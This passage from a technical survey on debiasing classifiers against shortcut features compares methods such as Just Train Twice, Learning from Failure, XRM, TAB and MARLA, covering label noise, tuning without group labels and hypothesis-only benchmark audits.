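| CelebA, Just Train Twice | 82.2% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 15.1% |
| CelebA, entropy-based debiasing | 82.6% | 79.7% | 81.1% | 77.8% |

Label noise hardly affects standard training, but Just Train Twice does very badly with it. On Waterbirds with 20% noise, its average accuracy is 13.5%, far below the 50% of random guessing, so the main model must have learned to give the opposite of the correct answer. This can happen because the method adds extra copies of the images that the biased model flags. A biased model that always followed the background would flag about 911 mislabelled aligned images and 192 correctly labelled conflicting ones.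 With 100 copies of each, about 80% of the images in the main model's training data would have the wrong label.

Learning from Failure also collapses on CelebA, but not on Waterbirds. While the main model still predicts the true class of a mislabelled image, both it and the biased model have a high loss, so the image's relative-difficulty weight stays near 0.5. If the main model starts to fit the wrong label, its loss falls and the weight rises towards 1, which pushes the model to fit the wrong label more closely. This feedback might have started on CelebA but not on Waterbirds, though the results don't show whether it did.

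Knowing the true group labels doesn't solve the problem. Group DRO uses them, but it still gives more weight to groups with higher loss. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 90.6% to 52.2% with 30% label noise. The accuracy of Automatic Feature Reweighting, which also relies on the loss, fell from 88.3% to 52.9%.

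These results limit Kumar's argument that false alarms do little harm. Giving a mislabelled example extra weight pushes the main model toward the wrong answer. The blur test would probably flag mislabelled images too, because a network has to memorise each wrong label individually.

### Using uncertainty instead of loss

The loss depends on the recorded label, so a wrong label raises it. Oh and colleagues use the entropy of the model's prediction, which depends only on the predicted probabilities p_j:

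entropy = −(sum over all labels j of p_j × ln p_j)

A model that is sure of its answer has low entropy, whatever the recorded label is. The table shows some made-up cases.

| Image | Recorded label | Model's probability of "landbird" | Loss | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | landbird | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Landbird on land | waterbird (wrong) | 0.98 | 3.91 | 0.10 |
| Landbird on water, model unsure | landbird | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
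| Landbird on water, model sure of the background | landbird | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.10 |

Ranking by loss puts the mislabelled image above the conflicting image with the uncertain prediction, while ranking by entropy reverses the order. But entropy misses the conflicting image in the last row, because the model is just as confident there as it is on an ordinary landbird in a forest. A detector based on errors works well when its model follows the shortcut confidently, but one based on entropy needs a model that has learned the shortcut and is less confident when other features contradict it.

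Oh and colleagues therefore train their biased model to avoid both memorisation and overconfidence. Its loss is 2 − 2p, where p is the probability of the recorded label. This is twice the generalised cross-entropy with q = 1, so examples with a very low p have almost no effect on training. A penalty on confident predictions keeps the model unsure about unusual images, and the final prediction averages several snapshots of the network taken during training with added random noise. The method then flags the images whose predictions have unusually high entropy and copies them, as Just Train Twice does.

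They also prove, for a linear model with many binary features, that the examples the model is most uncertain about tend to be those whose features least resemble their true class. Wrong labels are no more common among these examples than in the whole dataset, but they are more common among high-loss examples.

On Waterbirds with 30% label noise, up to 30% of the flagged images came from the two conflicting groups, which make up 5% of the training set. A model that classified perfectly by background would have reached only about 11%, because it would also have flagged mislabeled images from the other groups. Most flagged images were still false alarms, but they did less damage because fewer of them were mislabeled.

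### Why removing wrong labels first doesn't work

Another idea is to clean the labels before looking for conflicts. Ahn and Yun (2022), in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, tried several existing methods for finding wrong labels. On a biased dataset with almost 5,000 wrong labels, nearly all the methods removed almost all the mislabeled examples, but they also removed conflicting ones. Both mislabeled and conflicting examples are hard to learn, and the cleaning methods treat difficulty as a sign of a wrong label.

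When Ahn and Yun used the true group labels to give conflicting examples 50 times the normal weight, the cleaning methods kept them and still removed the wrong labels. They conclude that the conflicting examples need extra weight before the cleaning starts, and that the weight should not depend on the recorded labels. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a biased model briefly on everything. Then, at the start of each epoch, split the examples into a low-loss and a high-loss cluster and continue training only on the low-loss one, which should contain mostly correctly labelled aligned examples.
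2. Compute the entropy of the biased model's prediction for each example, and draw examples for the main model in proportion to it.
3. Train the main model on these examples with a method that resists wrong labels. The best choice was generalised cross-entropy, which Nam and colleagues had used to make a model more biased.

The table gives accuracy on test sets where the shortcut doesn't help. "Noise" is the share of training labels replaced at random.

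| Method | Colored MNIST, 1% conflicting, 10% noise | Colored MNIST, 5% conflicting, 50% noise | Corrupted CIFAR-10, 1% conflicting, 10% noise | Biased Action Recognition, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 39.24% | 70.13% | 25.43% | 54.37% |
| Learning from Failure | 29.87% | 57.97% | 24.51% | 53.62% |
| Just Train Twice | 63.24% | 77.16% | 23.75% | 55.67% |
| Generalised cross-entropy only | 19.52% | 73.45% | 24.96% | 56.39% |
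| Ahn and Yun's method | 91.81% | 94.55% | 26.05% | 62.30% |

Their method gains more than 50 points over standard training in the first column, but only 0.6 points on Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% conflicting images, which is within the variation between runs. Entropy is therefore not a reliable guide on every dataset.

Just Train Twice improves on standard training in both Colored MNIST columns, although it collapsed on Waterbirds. This may be because Colored MNIST has ten classes. A mislabelled seven can get any of nine wrong labels, so "seven" can remain the most common label for that shape even when mislabelled sevens are copied many times. Waterbirds has only two classes, so all mislabelled birds of a given type get the same wrong label, and extra copies can more easily make that label the most common.

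### Wrong labels concentrated in the rare groups

The experiments above spread the wrong labels evenly. In practice, the shortcut may mislead annotators too, so that they label a waterbird in a forest as a landbird. The wrong label then agrees with the background, and the biased model appears to be right. If 60% of the 240 conflicting images in Waterbirds had such labels, a model that always predicted from the background would flag only 96 of them.

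Some methods for correcting labels also fail on these mistakes. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) proposes using the labels of similar examples to correct each label before retraining a network's last layer. It assumes that the rest of the network was trained on clean data. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* tested this method on Waterbirds with wrong labels only in the conflicting groups. Worst-group accuracy fell from 88.1% when 10% of those labels were wrong to 7.5% when 60% were. At 60%, most waterbirds on land are labelled "landbird", so the method changes correct labels to match those of their wrongly labelled neighbours.

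The paper's own method reached 78.3% at the 60% level. It gives more weight to training images whose features resemble those of validation images with the same class label from a conflicting group. It does not use a biased model's errors, but it needs validation images with correct class and group labels. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also relies on a clean set with group labels, and reports only a slight loss of worst-group accuracy when up to 40% of the other labels are wrong. Both methods distinguish noise from conflict using group labels, which biased models are meant to make unnecessary.

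### Examples that are only difficult

An example can also be hard to learn because it is rare or complicated. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, found that the time a network takes to learn an example doesn't distinguish these examples well from mislabelled ones. In a dataset that mixed handwritten digits with the more complicated CIFAR-10 photographs, the network learned many correctly labelled photographs as slowly as mislabelled examples. A biased model stopped early would put both kinds of example in its error set.

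One alternative is to train a network on half of the data until it makes no mistakes, continue training it on the other half, and record when it starts to misclassify each example from the first half. The network forgets mislabelled examples quickly, rare ones slowly and complicated ones hardly at all. On CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels, this method ranked a mislabelled example above a correctly labelled one 94% of the time, compared with 58% to 90% for measures based on the original training.

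However, this method probably can't separate wrong labels from shortcut conflicts. When Maini and colleagues trained a network to tell horses from aeroplanes, the first examples it forgot included horses against the sky and aeroplanes against green backgrounds. It forgot these just as it forgets mislabelled images, presumably because it had memorised them as exceptions to the rule that the background indicates the class.

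In *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence*, Jung, Song and colleagues (2024) tested self-influence, which estimates how much the loss on a training example would rise if it were left out of training. It is a standard way to find wrong labels, because the other examples don't support a wrong label. But its precision in finding shortcut-conflicting examples was mostly below 25%. They explain that a seagull in a desert still looks like other seagulls, so the model can partly learn the right answer from those.

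To find more conflicting examples, Jung and colleagues compute the score from a model trained for only five epochs with generalised cross-entropy, before it learns much about the intended feature. This raises precision on data without added noise. It should also remove the difference between conflicting and mislabelled examples, since a model that has learned only the shortcut would not predict the given label in either case.

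A person looking at the flagged examples can often easily tell a mislabelled one, such as a sparrow labelled "waterbird", from a correctly labelled one that conflicts with the shortcut, such as a gull in a forest. The difficulty arises when the flags go into a main model's training without anyone checking them.

### Easy examples from which the main model learns the task

The second kind of mistake involves examples that the biased model gets right. Most methods reduce these examples' influence on the assumption that the main model would also use the shortcut on them. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, tested this assumption on MultiNLI and on FEVER, where the task is to decide whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or does neither.

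The main model was BERT. One biased model was a copy of BERT that saw only the hypothesis or the claim, and the other was TinyBERT, which saw the whole input. Amirkhani and Pilehvar looked only at "easy" examples, those that both the main model and the biased model classified correctly, and checked whether the two relied on the same words. For each word, they removed it from the input and measured how far the model's raw score for the correct label fell:

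effect of a word = (score with the word) − (score without it)

This gives a list of effects for each model. They compared the two lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the effects are in the same proportions and about 0 when they are unrelated. For the model with partial input, they compared only the words it could see.

To decide how low the similarity must be before two models count as different, they drew 250 easy examples for each combination of dataset and biased model, 1,000 in all. Two annotators looked at the effects and judged whether the models had used similar evidence. They agreed on 87.5% to 90% of a shared sample, and the similarity score separated their two categories well (the area under the ROC curve was between 0.925 and 0.974, where 1 is perfect). The threshold based on these judgements gave the following results for MultiNLI:

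| Biased model | Easy examples | Share of the 9,815 validation pairs | Main model relied on different words |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, hypothesis only | 5,381 | 54.8% | 1,723 (32.0%) |
| TinyBERT | 6,090 | 62.0% | 1,973 (32.4%) |

On FEVER, the share was also about a third for the model that saw only the claim, but close to half for TinyBERT. In one MultiNLI example, the biased model predicted contradiction mostly because the hypothesis contained "never". BERT also used "worked" in the premise and the phrase "never worked" in the hypothesis, so it was comparing the two sentences.

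Amirkhani and Pilehvar conclude that the main model may not use a shortcut that is present in an example, so what matters is how the model treats the example. They found that the main model, BERT, differed from the biased model most often when the evidence supported the claim. The two differed least often when the evidence refuted it, where BERT tended to use the same cues as the biased model. They suggest taking the class into account when setting weights, for example by reducing the weight of "supports" examples less.

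They add that a main model that uses different words from the biased model may still be relying on another shortcut. A third is therefore not an estimate of how many easy examples the main model solves properly. The true share could also be higher, because a main model that uses the same hypothesis words as the biased model may combine them with the premise, and the comparison for the hypothesis-only model ignores the premise.

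The human check is also limited because the annotators were the researchers, who judged lists of word effects. Their judgements support using the similarity score to summarise those lists, but they don't show that removing single words reveals how a model reaches its answer. The experiment ran a fully trained main model on validation examples, so it doesn't directly measure what an easy example contributes during training.

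### The cost of giving sound examples less weight

Jung and colleagues found direct evidence of that harm using data with no shortcut to remove. They trained models on versions of Corrupted CIFAR-10 with many conflicting images. Because the dataset has ten classes, the type of corruption doesn't help predict the object when 90% of the images are conflicting.

| Method | 20% conflicting | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% (no shortcut) |
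|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 59.47% | 65.64% | 71.33% | 74.90% | 76.03% |
| Learning from Failure | 59.78% | 60.56% | 60.35% | 62.52% | 63.42% |
| Standard training, then fine-tuning on flagged images | 62.78% | 65.61% | 70.61% | 73.20% | 73.57% |

Learning from Failure loses 12.6 points when there is no shortcut. Some images are still easier than others for its biased model, and the method gives these less weight, although they are the clearest pictures of their class. The fine-tuning method of Jung and colleagues loses only 2.5 points, probably because it starts from a model that has already learned from all the images at full weight. Since the training data alone can't show which feature is a shortcut, researchers may not know in advance whether their dataset belongs in the last column.

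Researchers developing these methods had seen the problem before Amirkhani and Pilehvar's paper. Utama and colleagues warned in *Mind the Trade-off* that earlier methods lose accuracy on ordinary test data, which contain more varied examples than the tests for shortcuts. Their main remedy is to weight easy examples by the biased model's confidence instead of discarding them.

Down-weighting easy examples instead of discarding them helps with lucky guesses. A hypothesis-only model from He and colleagues scored 52.5% on MultiNLI. If cues in the hypothesis gave it the right label for some pairs and it picked one of the three labels at random for the rest, the cues would account for 29% of pairs and chance for another 24%, so nearly half of its correct answers would be luck. A rule that discards every easy example would discard all of these lucky guesses. A weight of 1 − p, where p is the model's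 probability for the correct label, would keep about two-thirds of their weight if the model gave each label a probability of one third.

Annealing and confidence regularisation recover more of the signal. Utama and colleagues found that annealing improved the accuracy of reweighted models on ordinary data.

These measures reduce the waste but don't answer the main objection. Reweighting gives two pairs the same weight if the biased model assigns them the same p, whether BERT compares the sentences in both or only looks for "never". Gradual weights don't always prevent the loss either. Learning from Failure uses them and still lost 12.6 points.

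Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021) come somewhat closer in *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*. They build the biased model from the main model's early layers, train the two together, and report high accuracy on ordinary data and competitive results on tests for shortcuts. This biased model is more likely to use the same cues as the main model. But the main model's later layers can combine those cues with the rest of the input, so the biased model's correct answers don't show which examples the main model solves by the shortcut alone.

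## Can a biased model be tuned without group labels?

Most researchers choose a biased model's settings, such as the stopping epoch or the strength of a penalty, by measuring worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. Without those labels, the older methods mostly perform about as well as standard training or worse. Several newer methods do much better, but each assumes something about the shortcut that the training data can't confirm.

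### Choosing settings by average accuracy

Liu and colleagues tuned each of three methods twice, once for worst-group accuracy on the validation set and once for average accuracy, which needs no group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test set.

| Dataset | Method | Tuned for worst group | Tuned for average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 1.2 |
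| Waterbirds | Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 1.8 |
| Waterbirds | Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% | 1.4 |
| CelebA | CVaR DRO | 64.4% | 36.1% | 1.8 |
| CelebA | Learning from Failure | 77.2% | 24.4% | 3.2 |
| CelebA | Just Train Twice | 81.1% | 40.6% | 2.0 |

When tuned for average accuracy, Just Train Twice did about as well as the standard training of Sagawa and colleagues, which reached 60.0% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA. Learning from Failure did much worse. Liu and colleagues found that this tuning typically selects weaker penalties on large parameters and more training epochs.

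The ratio in the last column is close to a measure that Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, call the price of unawareness:

price of unawareness = (best worst-group test accuracy of any setting) ÷ (worst-group test accuracy of the setting with the best average validation accuracy)

A ratio of 1 means that tuning without group labels works as well as tuning with them. The ratios in the table may slightly understate the benefit of group labels, because Liu and colleagues chose the better setting on the validation set, and another setting might have done better on the test set.

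A second measure is for people who can't tune at all. In their appendix, Espinosa Zarlenga et al. define it as the mean worst-group accuracy over all the settings tried, which is the accuracy to expect from a setting picked at random. That setting can be poor even if it falls within the recommended ranges. Joshi and colleagues tried many such settings for eight methods, and the worst ones reached at most 30% of the worst-group accuracy of the best.

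Average accuracy is a poor guide because the validation set usually comes from the same source as the training set, so the shortcut works there too. Suppose 95% of the validation images are aligned. A model that follows the background might be right on 99% of the aligned images and 60% of the conflicting ones, an average of 97.1%. A model that has learned more about birds might be right on 96% and 85%, an average of 95.5%, so choosing by average accuracy would favor the first model.

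Stopping training when average validation accuracy stops improving can also end it too soon. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds, accuracy on aligned validation images fell for many epochs before recovering, while accuracy on conflicting ones kept rising. Average accuracy fell too, so this rule would have stopped training just as the network was starting to rely less on the shortcut.

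Worst-class accuracy is another option that needs no group labels. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* lists results for Just Train Twice tuned this way, next to the original results with group labels:

| Dataset | Standard training, tuned by worst class | Just Train Twice, tuned by worst class | Just Train Twice, tuned by worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 71.2% | 86.7% |
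| CelebA | 57.6% | 48.3% | 81.1% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 65.1% | 72.6% |
| CivilComments | 63.2% | 51.0% | 69.3% |

This is better than tuning for average accuracy, but Just Train Twice still does worse than standard training on three of the four datasets. Pezeshki and colleagues list the same four figures in the middle column, so the two papers' measurements are probably not independent.

### The stopping epoch

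Of these settings, results are most sensitive to the epoch at which the biased model stops training. Liu and colleagues varied it between 20 and 100 on Waterbirds, and worst-group accuracy was high only between about 40 and 60 epochs. They attribute the drop on either side to less informative error sets. A biased model that stops too late has memorised many of the conflicting images, while the errors of one that stops too early probably come mostly from class imbalance and a general lack of training.

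Pezeshki and colleagues also plotted how worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds depends on the stopping epoch when earlier methods are used to find the groups. Accuracy was 79% with the best stopping epoch and 68% with no early stopping, compared with 87% for Group DRO with human group labels.

The right epoch to stop training a biased model on one dataset can't be assumed to suit another. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measured the share of shortcut-conflicting training images that a network still misclassified as training went on. This share fell quickly on both Waterbirds and CelebA, but at different rates.

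How fast a network learns the shortcut also matters. Joshi and colleagues built a dataset, SpuCoSun, in which the network must recognise the type of place (recreational, residential, cultural or infrastructure) and the shortcut is an object in the picture. In one version, each class always has the same object, such as a golf ball for recreational places. In the other, the object varies, so a recreational place may have a golf ball, a tennis ball or a basketball, and the network takes longer to learn the shortcut. Just Train Twice had a worst-group accuracy of 63.5% with the fast shortcut and 55.8% with the slow one, even though Joshi and colleagues tuned it with group labels. Balancing the true groups gave 64.4% on the fast version and 69.9% on the slow one, so the slow version isn't harder in general. With the slow shortcut, the biased model had already begun to use the intended feature,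 and the inferred groups were less accurate.

### How many labels are enough

If group labels are needed only for tuning, a small number may do. Liu and colleagues tuned Just Train Twice on random fractions of the usual validation sets:

| Validation set | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| all of it | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| one fifth | 84.0% | 81.1% |
| one tenth | 86.9% | 81.1% |
| one twentieth | 76.0% | 82.2% |

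Accuracy drops on Waterbirds when only one twentieth of the validation set is used, although the caption in the paper names CelebA. That twentieth is about 60 images split among four groups, so the smallest group has at most 15, and a single image changes its accuracy by roughly 7 points or more. One twentieth of the CelebA validation set is 993 images. If blond men are as rare there as in the training set, only about nine of those images show them, so the good result on CelebA may be partly luck.

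Annotating 119 images takes little work, but tuning with them takes a lot of computation. Each combination of settings requires training a biased model, training a main model using its flags, and measuring the main model's worst-group accuracy. Joshi and colleagues estimate that tuning methods that infer groups therefore takes about 100 times as much computation as tuning other methods. They suggest checking the inferred groups directly against the labelled validation examples, which avoids training a main model for every setting. In their experiments, better groups mostly went with better main models, so this could remove most of the computation, though it still needs group labels.

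Thorough tuning can also change conclusions about a method. Li and colleagues found that on UrbanCars, a dataset with two shortcuts, most methods reduce reliance on one shortcut and increase reliance on the other. Joshi and colleagues tried 16 random combinations of settings per method on the same dataset. This improved worst-group accuracy by 23% on average, and by up to 37%, over the results Li and colleagues had reported, so some of the poor performance came from the settings.

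The labels also have to cover the right groups. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation* proves a result about Group DRO trained with one group missing from its list. For at least one choice of missing group, either standard training already does as well as possible on the remaining groups, or some solution that Group DRO could choose has a higher loss on the missing group than standard training does. Training with incomplete labels therefore comes with no guarantee.

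Partial group labels didn't help in an experiment with GRACE, a registry of heart patients. The researchers tuned each method using only age groups and then tested it on every combination of age and sex. Standard training had a worst-group accuracy of 91.1%, and Just Train Twice had 86.4%.

### Environment inference

Creager and colleagues (2021) use a biased model's predictions to divide the training examples into two "environments", meaning parts of the data in which the shortcut has a different relation to the label. The method is called environment inference for invariant learning, or EIIL. It gives each example i a membership q_i between 0 and 1 for each environment. As Joshi and colleagues describe it, the method then looks for the memberships that maximise the size of

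d/dw [ (1 ÷ N) × sum over examples of q_i × loss(w × model's output, label) ], evaluated at w = 1

N is the number of examples, and w is a factor that multiplies all the model's scores. The derivative measures whether the loss in an environment would fall if the model became more or less confident. If the derivative is zero, the model's confidence is about right in that environment.

Suppose 95% of the examples in a two-class dataset are aligned with the shortcut, and a model always follows the shortcut with 95% confidence. An example contributes −(1 − p) × ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) to the derivative, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label.

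- An aligned example has p = 0.95 and contributes about −0.15. The model should be more confident on it.
- A conflicting example has p = 0.05 and contributes about +2.80. The model should be much less confident on it.

In 100 examples, the derivatives of the 95 aligned ones add up to −14 and those of the five conflicting ones add up to +14. They cancel, so the model looks well adjusted on the data as a whole. Separating the aligned examples from the conflicting ones gives two environments whose derivatives are as large as possible in magnitude, and moving any example to the wrong side makes both smaller.

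With two classes and a fixed model, the sign of an example's contribution depends only on whether the model classifies it correctly. The best split under this formula therefore separates the examples the model gets wrong from those it gets right, as Just Train Twice does. Here, however, each combination of class and environment then becomes a group, and the main model is trained on these groups with Group DRO, so there is no need to choose how many copies of each misclassified example to make.

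Environment inference therefore has the same problem with the stopping epoch. In the results that Pezeshki and colleagues collected, tuning without validation group labels lowered worst-group accuracy from 78.7% to 64.5% on Waterbirds, from 77.8% to 41.7% on CelebA, and from 70.0% to 64.7% on MultiNLI.

### Cross-risk minimisation

Pezeshki and colleagues designed cross-risk minimisation (XRM) to need no group labels at any stage. Two ideas replace the stopping epoch. The method judges each example by a network that did not train on it, and it changes labels during training to strengthen the shortcut. It works as follows:

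1. Assign each training example at random to network A or network B. Each network trains only on its own half.
2. At every training step, use each network to predict the labels of the examples in the other network's half.
3. If a prediction differs from an example's current label, replace the label with the prediction, with a probability that depends on the network's confidence.
4. Continue until training converges.
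5. Repeat this for several combinations of settings, and keep the one with the most changed labels at the end.
6. Flag every example that at least one of the two chosen networks misclassifies.

The probability in step 3 is

(p − 1/n) × n ÷ (n − 1)

where n is the number of classes and p is the probability that the network gives its predicted label. With two classes, a guess at p = 0.5 never changes a label, p = 0.75 does so half the time and p = 0.95 does so 90% of the time. At the start of training, when the networks know nothing, they therefore change few labels. The method repeats the draw at every step, so a mistake that persists will almost certainly change the label eventually, even at moderate confidence. At p = 0.6, for example, the chance is 20% per step and 99% over 20 steps.

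Suppose a waterbird in a forest belongs to A's half. B was not trained on the image and predicts "landbird" from the trees with 95% confidence, so the image's label in A's training data probably changes to "landbird". A then has one fewer example that contradicts the background rule, which makes it more likely to change B's labels in the same way. Pezeshki and colleagues call this an "echo chamber". Without the label changes, many conflicting images would not be flagged, as happens with an ordinary network. When the researchers removed either the held-out predictions or the label changes, the method stopped working well.

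Pezeshki and colleagues tune the biased model using the number of labels changed in step 5 instead of worst-group accuracy. Each change is a confident mistake on an unseen example, which they treat as evidence that the network relies on the shortcut. They try ten hyperparameter combinations and discard any that misclassifies a whole class. On Waterbirds, the percentage of changed labels correlated strongly with the main model's worst-group accuracy, and the selected combination led to 87.3%. Quite different learning rates and penalties did nearly as well, so the method is much less sensitive to these settings than Just Train Twice is to its stopping epoch.

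Flagging an example when either network is wrong could almost double the false alarms. If each network misclassified 2% of the aligned examples independently, the rule would flag about 4% of them. But the label changes push the two networks towards the same predictions, and on Waterbirds they nearly always agreed.

The same rule also works on validation examples, which neither network has seen, so researchers can tune the main model by its worst-group accuracy on the inferred groups. The table shows the results for a main model trained with Group DRO. In the "no group labels" column, the classes serve as the groups. The test always uses the true groups.

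| Dataset | No group labels | Human group labels | XRM groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.3% | 86.5% | 88.1% |
| CelebA | 68.4% | 88.3% | 89.1% |
| MultiNLI | 68.6% | 73.4% | 72.1% |
| CivilComments | 66.6% | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Colored MNIST | 9.9% | 10.1% | 69.7% |
| MetaShift | 72.5% | 80.3% | 77.5% |
| ImageNet with changed backgrounds | 78.3% | 78.2% | 78.2% |

Pezeshki and colleagues report an average of 80.4% on the first four datasets, against 80.6% with human labels and 67.3% with no group labels, though the rows in their table average 80.5% with human labels and 67.7% with none. The large gain on Colored MNIST has more to do with the human labels, which split the data into one group where colour agrees with the label 80% of the time and another where it agrees 90% of the time. Colour is a good shortcut in both groups, so they don't separate aligned digits from conflicting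 ones.

The inferred groups are less reliable when the main model is trained in other ways, such as subsampling, which discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest. On CivilComments, subsampling reached 71.1% with human groups, 65.4% with classes only and 44.6% with XRM groups. On Waterbirds, it reached 87.1% with human groups and 77.7% with XRM groups. Pezeshki and colleagues do not explain these drops, but one possible reason is that an inferred group can be very small, in which case subsampling discards most of the data. Subsampling also did badly with human groups on MultiNLI, reaching 52.4% against 72.0% with XRM groups, but the 52.4% has a standard deviation of 25.8 points over ten runs.

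XRM can lead to high accuracy without recovering the groups people have in mind. In an experiment with photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, the researchers held out the photographs for testing and compared XRM's two environments with the other three styles. On a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), the match was 0.37 for houses and 0.00 for dogs. Yet a main model trained with XRM's environments reached 77.3% accuracy on its worst test style, compared with 77.7% using the human style labels and 71.6% using random environments.

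Bias amplification, a 2023 method that gives each example an auxiliary variable to absorb what the network learns quickly, also does well without group labels. It averages 79.8% on the four main datasets in the paper's table of results, although the text names Just Train Twice, at 58.9%, as the next best method after XRM.

### Methods with fewer settings

Another way to avoid tuning is to have less to tune. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose Targeted Augmentations for Bias Mitigation (TAB), which uses the whole training history instead of one stopping epoch:

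1. Train a network in the standard way and record the loss on every training example after every epoch.
2. Within each class, divide the examples into two clusters with similar loss histories.
3. Treat the smaller cluster as the conflicting examples, and copy random members of it until both clusters have the same size.
4. Train the main model from scratch on the enlarged data.

This removes the need to choose a stopping epoch or a number of copies, because the cluster sizes determine the number of copies. On both Waterbirds and CelebA, the smaller cluster had a notably higher share of conflicting images than the training set. The method adds no settings of its own, while Just Train Twice has two. Espinosa Zarlenga et al. list several other methods that need no group labels, but these have from one to six or more settings, which someone still has to choose without group labels.

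TAB still requires choosing the network's ordinary settings, such as the learning rate, by average accuracy. It also splits every class into two clusters, even when the data contain no shortcut. In a class without a shortcut, the smaller cluster would probably contain difficult or mislabelled examples, and TAB would copy those.

*Rank-Constrained Adaptation* (2026) uses an ordinary model as the biased model. Its method, MARLA, trains this model on 80% of the training data. It then weights each example in the other 20% in proportion to e^(γ(1 − p)), where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label and γ is a setting. Next, it finds the k directions in the model's internal features along which the weighted examples vary most, and learns a correction to the model's scores using only these directions. Because the weights are bounded, a few very badly misclassified examples cannot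 dominate.

MARLA has two settings, k and γ, whose range is narrowed using the data. The remaining values are compared by worst-class accuracy on the validation set. Tuned this way, MARLA reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.1% on Waterbirds, 82.8% on CelebA, 71.6% on CivilComments and 69.7% on MultiNLI. Tuning with full group labels gave 90.7%, 85.0%, 72.9% and 69.6%, so the labels improved accuracy by at most 2.2 points. On records from intensive-care patients, MARLA reached 78.2%, compared with 72.1% for standard training.

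Good results on the common datasets may not carry over to others. The same 2026 paper tested EVaLS, another recent method, without group labels. Its worst-group accuracy was 80.7% on Waterbirds, against 69.1% for standard training, but it had only 38.9% on CivilComments, against 63.2%, and 43.0% on GRACE, against 93.3%. These results come from the designers of a competing method, who may not have found the best settings for EVaLS. The experiments include no independent test of MARLA, and its designers acknowledge that it can go wrong when incorrect labels or badly calibrated probabilities make an example look like a failure.

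### Two worlds with the same training data

Lin, Zhu and colleagues showed in *ZIN* (2022) that shortcuts cannot in general be identified from the training data alone. Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate this with four two-class versions of Colored MNIST. In each, the digit's shape and colour both predict the label in training, but at test time only one still does, and the other agrees with the label in only 10% of cases.

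| Version | Shape agrees with label in training | Colour agrees with label in training | Feature that still works at test time | Standard training | XRM with Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 85% | shape | 37% | 71% |
| 2 | 75% | 85% | colour | 85% | 57% |
| 3 | 85% | 75% | shape | 67% | 82% |
| 4 | 85% | 75% | colour | 75% | 40% |

Versions 1 and 2 have identical training data, and so do versions 3 and 4. A method that uses only the training data must treat both versions of a pair the same, so if it learns to use shape, it will do badly when colour is the reliable feature. Tuning on a validation set from the same source doesn't help, because that set is also identical in both versions. Even a rule designed with both tests in mind could guarantee only about 55% accuracy on versions 1 and 2 together, where guessing would give 50%.

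Dividing the data into environments doesn't avoid this problem. The division can reveal the reliable feature only if, once we know that feature, also knowing the environment doesn't help us predict the label. We can't check this condition without already knowing which feature is reliable.

XRM works in versions 1 and 3 because it treats whatever the networks learn most easily as the shortcut, and colour is easier to learn than shape. In versions 2 and 4, colour is the feature the task is about, and XRM scores 28 and 35 points lower than standard training. Assuming that the easiest feature is the shortcut is often reasonable, but it depends on the task. For example, a model that sorts fruit by ripeness should use colour.

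XRM also has to assume that the examples it flags are labeled correctly. CrossSplit, a 2023 method that also trains two networks on separate halves of the data, instead treats a confident mistake on a held-out example as a sign of a wrong label.

The next table gives the main assumption behind each way of tuning or sorting without group labels.

| Method | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Tuning by average accuracy | Settings that are best for most examples are also best for the rare groups |
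| Tuning by worst-class accuracy | The class with the lowest accuracy contains the group that the shortcut harms |
| Environment inference | The model relies on the shortcut at the epoch where training stops |
| Strong weight decay, chosen by the variance of p (Yenamandra and colleagues) | The network's errors come from the shortcut |
| XRM | The easiest feature is the shortcut, and confident held-out mistakes are not wrong labels |
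| TAB | Conflicting examples form the smaller cluster of loss histories in their class |
| MARLA | Examples with a low probability for the correct label represent the failing groups, and their errors lie in a few directions |

The first assumption fails on Waterbirds and CelebA, and most of the others have failed on at least one dataset. All the assumptions are easier to defend when someone knows what the task is meant to test. A little outside data can also settle the question. In the first pair of Colored MNIST versions, ten labelled digits from the test source would be enough to distinguish them, because colour would agree with the label on about one of the ten in version 1 and on eight or nine in version 2.

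## Can a biased model audit a benchmark before release?

A benchmark measures an ability only if a model needs that ability to answer the questions. Researchers can check this by giving the questions to a model that cannot use the ability, such as one that never sees the photograph a question is about. The questions this biased model answers correctly are the ones to flag, because a stronger model might also get them right without the ability under test. In training data, the useful examples to flag are instead the ones the biased model gets wrong.

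### Hypothesis-only tests

This kind of audit became common in natural language inference, the task that SNLI and MultiNLI test. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67% of the SNLI test pairs and about 53% of the MultiNLI pairs correctly, while always choosing the most common label gives about 35%.

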